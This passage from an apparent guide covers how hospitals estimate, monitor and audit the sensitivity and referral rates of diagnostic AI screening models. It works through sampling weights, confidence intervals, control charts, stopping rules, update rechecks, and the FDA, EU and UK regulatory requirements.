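The labelled sample has to include patients the model clears. Labelling everyone is simplest but may take too long. The hospital can instead label all the referred cases and a random sample of the cleared ones, then give each sampled cleared case more weight.

Suppose the model refers 800 of 4,000 patients, as positive or uncertain, and clears the other 3,200. Clinicians find disease in 90 of the 800. They also check a random 400 of the cleared patients and find disease in two. Each of these 400 represents eight cleared patients, so the estimated number of missed cases is 16. The model therefore refers an estimated 90/106, or 85%, of patients with disease. Counting only the two missed cases found in the sample would give 90/92, or 98%.

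This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two missed cases. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be from 4 to 58, which puts the share between 61% and 95%. If clinicians checked 1,600 cleared patients and found eight with disease, the range for the share would narrow to 74–92%. The routine readings from the silent period can help find more missed cases because they cover every patient.

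The weights also apply to the referral curve. Without them, confident cases would be underrepresented, and the curve would describe a different mix of patients from the clinic's.

### How many diseased patients the test needs

When every case has a label, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of diseased patients and z is 1.96. The table shows the interval when the model finds 90% of them. The last two columns give the number of patients the hospital would have to screen to find that many with disease.

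| Diseased cases found | 95% interval | Screened at 10% prevalence | Screened at 2.4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | 500 | 2,100 |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% | 2,000 | 8,300 |
| 360 of 400 | 87–93% | 4,000 | 16,700 |

A model that finds 90 of 100 diseased patients may still fall below the British minimum of 85% sensitivity, because its true sensitivity could be 83%. Finding 180 of 200 is just enough to show that it meets the minimum. Specificity is easier to measure in screening, where most patients are healthy. If the model clears 850 of 1,000 healthy patients, the confidence interval for its specificity is about 83% to 87%.

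A small clinic that sees little disease may need years to collect 100 diseased cases. It could pool its results with those of clinics that use the same cameras and serve similar patients, or add diseased cases from its archive, as long as the archived cases are no more severe than the ones it usually sees.

### Repairing on one part and testing on another

A new threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, as it did in the Korean study of pneumothorax in small children. The hospital should fit any repair on the earlier part of its sample and test it on the later part. This split also shows whether the repair still works a few weeks later. All of a patient's images should go in the same part.

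Both parts need enough diseased patients. If each needs 100, a clinic with 2.4% prevalence would have to screen about 8,300 people. A hospital with fewer cases can choose a repair that needs fewer labels, such as split referral, and save most of its labelled cases for the test.

If the repair fails, the hospital can try another, but it then needs new test cases. A hospital that keeps trying repairs on the same cases will eventually find one that passes by luck.

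### Adopt, restrict or reject

The confidence interval for sensitivity helps the hospital decide whether to use the model. Suppose the hospital requires 85% sensitivity. If the whole interval lies above 85%, the model is sensitive enough. If the model finds 75 of 100 diseased patients, the interval runs from 66% to 82%, all below 85%, so the hospital should repair or reject the model. If the interval includes 85%, the hospital should test the model on more cases, or use it only alongside a clinician who reads every image.

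A hospital can also restrict the model to certain patients, findings or cameras. For example, it might use software built for adults to look for pneumothorax in older children but ignore its output on enlarged hearts. If the hospital picks the restriction after seeing which group the model did best on, it should test the model again on new cases from that group.

Even an accurate model can overload a clinic. Suppose 100 patients arrive a day and the model refers 20% of them on average. The daily number of referrals will vary between about 12 and 28 by chance alone. A clinic that can handle exactly 20 referrals a day will build up a backlog after busy days, and quiet days won't reliably clear it. If the referral rate rises to 26% and the clinic can handle 22 a day, the backlog grows by four patients a day, or 200 in ten working weeks.

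The hospital should count positive and uncertain referrals separately, because a specialist appointment takes more of the clinic's time than reading an image.

### Monitoring the referral rate

Once the model is in use, the referral rate is the easiest thing to monitor. If the expected rate is r, the rate in a batch of n patients should nearly always lie within

r ± 3 √(r(1 − r)/n).

If the expected rate is 20%, the rate in batches of 400 cases should mostly stay between 14% and 26%. If nothing changes, only about one batch in 370 will fall outside these limits by chance. Batches of 100 give faster results, but their limits are 8% and 32%, so only large changes will show up.

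Real batches often vary more than the formula predicts, because patients photographed on the same day share staff, lighting and equipment. The hospital should check the limits against the batches from its silent period and widen them if necessary.

These limits catch sudden large changes but are slow to catch small ones. If the true rate rises from 20% to 23%, only about 8% of batches will exceed 26%. On average, the alarm will come after 13 batches, or about 5,200 patients. A cumulative sum is faster. After each batch, the hospital updates a running total:

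new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + batch rate − 21%).

The hospital investigates when the running total passes ten percentage points. At a true rate of 23%, that takes about six batches, or 2,400 patients. A second total can track falls in the rate in the same way.

The hospital should also monitor each camera separately. If the referral rate for one of four cameras rises to 32% while the others stay at 20%, the overall rate is only 23%. A separate batch of 400 from that camera would almost certainly set off the alarm.

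### Why a steady referral rate can hide a failure

The referral rate can stay the same while the model starts to refer the wrong patients. Suppose a clinic's model refers 200 of every 1,000 patients as uncertain, and 40 of those 200 have the disease. A new camera then lowers the scores of 30 of the diseased patients so much that the model confidently clears them, and they go home without a clinician seeing their images. The scores of 30 healthy patients move into the uncertain range, so the model still refers 200 patients, but only 10 of them have the disease.

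A rule that refers a fixed share of cases, such as the most uncertain 20%, can't raise this alarm, because its referral rate never changes. The hospital can instead monitor the entropy cut-off that produces the 20%, or the share of cases that would exceed the original cut-off. Score alignment creates the same problem for positive referral, so a hospital that uses it should also monitor the scores before alignment.

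These measures can't detect confident errors that leave the distribution of scores unchanged. To find those errors, clinicians have to check some of the cases the model handles alone.

### Auditing the retained cases

Each month, the hospital can draw a random sample of retained cases and have clinicians read them without seeing the model's result. If they find no errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. For example, if they find none in 300 cases, the rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

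A hospital can find a missed case even when nothing has changed. Suppose it accepts that 0.5% of the patients the model clears have the disease but would want to stop using the model at 2%. It audits 200 cleared patients a month and investigates if it finds four or more misses. It would investigate in about 2% of months if the true rate were 0.5%, and in about 57% of months if the rate were 2%, so it would probably notice a rise to 2% within two months.

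A random audit of cleared patients finds few misses when the disease is rare. If 2.4% of patients have the disease and the model's sensitivity is 90%, it misses two or three cases in every 1,000 patients. If it clears 800 of those patients, an audit of 300 of the cleared patients would find about one miss. The hospital can supplement the audit by checking whether patients who later receive a diagnosis had an earlier image that the model cleared.

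Referrals take less extra work to check because a clinician examines these patients anyway. The hospital only has to record what share of them have the disease. A fall in this share may mean more false alarms or less disease among the hospital's patients.

The clinicians' own work also needs checking. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US non-profit that reports on problems with medical devices. He warned that a hospital doesn't learn how often clinicians catch serious mistakes just by requiring a clinician to look at an image. The hospital can measure this by mixing old images with known diagnoses into the ones clinicians review.

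### When to stop

The hospital should agree on stopping rules before it starts using the model, while nobody depends on it. Schabacker advises hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene. One person may be able to override a single result, while somebody else decides whether to suspend the software or bring it back into use. The table gives an example of stopping rules.

| What happens | Response |
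|---|---|
| One batch falls outside the limits | Check cameras, refused images and patient mix |
| Two batches in a row fall outside the limits | Have clinicians read all images until somebody finds the cause |
| The monthly audit finds four or more missed cases | Suspend the model and check earlier cleared patients |
| The software version changes without notice | Suspend the model until it passes a recheck |
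| The backlog exceeds two weeks' work | Add staff or reduce the number of patients screened |

Raising the operating threshold should not be an automatic response to a backlog, because the model would miss more disease.

Suspending the model creates work for clinicians. In a clinic with 100 patients a day and a 20% referral rate, they would have to read 100 images a day instead of 20. The hospital needs a plan for the extra work, such as help from another site or a queue that puts urgent patients first. Without a plan, staff may be reluctant to stop a model they know is failing. Before restarting the model, the hospital should test it on new cases, because a repair that works on the cases that revealed the problem may not work on others.

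### Rechecks after a change of scanner or software

A software update is easy to test because the hospital can run both versions on the same images, and clinicians need to label only those on which the versions disagree. Suppose the old and new versions agree on 970 of 1,000 images. The new version clears 18 that the old one flagged, and 8 of these patients have the disease. It flags another 12 that the old one cleared, and 3 of these patients have the disease. Overall, the new version misses five more patients with the disease, and the hospital needs only 30 labels to find this out. The check is even quicker if the hospital has a stored set of local images with known diagnoses.

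A new scanner is harder to test because few patients will have images from both machines. The hospital can first compare the model's scores on images from each scanner, then label a fresh sample if the scores differ. Similar scores don't prove that the model still works, so the next audit should include extra cases from the new scanner. The hospital should run the same check when a scanner's own image-processing software changes.

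In the United States, a manufacturer can update a model without a new FDA application if the agency has already agreed to a plan for the changes. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) sets out the process. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the final guidance of August 2025, which also explains when a change still needs a new application. Because hospitals can't rely on a new application to alert them to an update, their contracts should require notice of every update and time to test it.

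### What regulators require

In the United States, most of the official advice is for manufacturers. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends testing a model on data from sites not used to develop it, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. It also asks manufacturers to explain how they chose their thresholds and to report results for different groups of patients. Manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after sale, the draft says, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. These recommendations are not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

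Testing at three sites is better than testing at one, but a hospital may resemble none of the three. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that testing before sale has limits, because tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinics change. The agency asked hospitals and companies what should trigger a closer evaluation, but did not propose any rules. In November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

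In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for users of high-risk systems, which in the 2024 text include many AI medical devices. Under Article 26, a hospital must monitor such a system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

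Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, reports that they also remove some double regulation. Hospitals should therefore check which duties still apply to a particular device.

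In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency is also working on new rules for AI. In October 2026, officials from the MHRA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed frameworks for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
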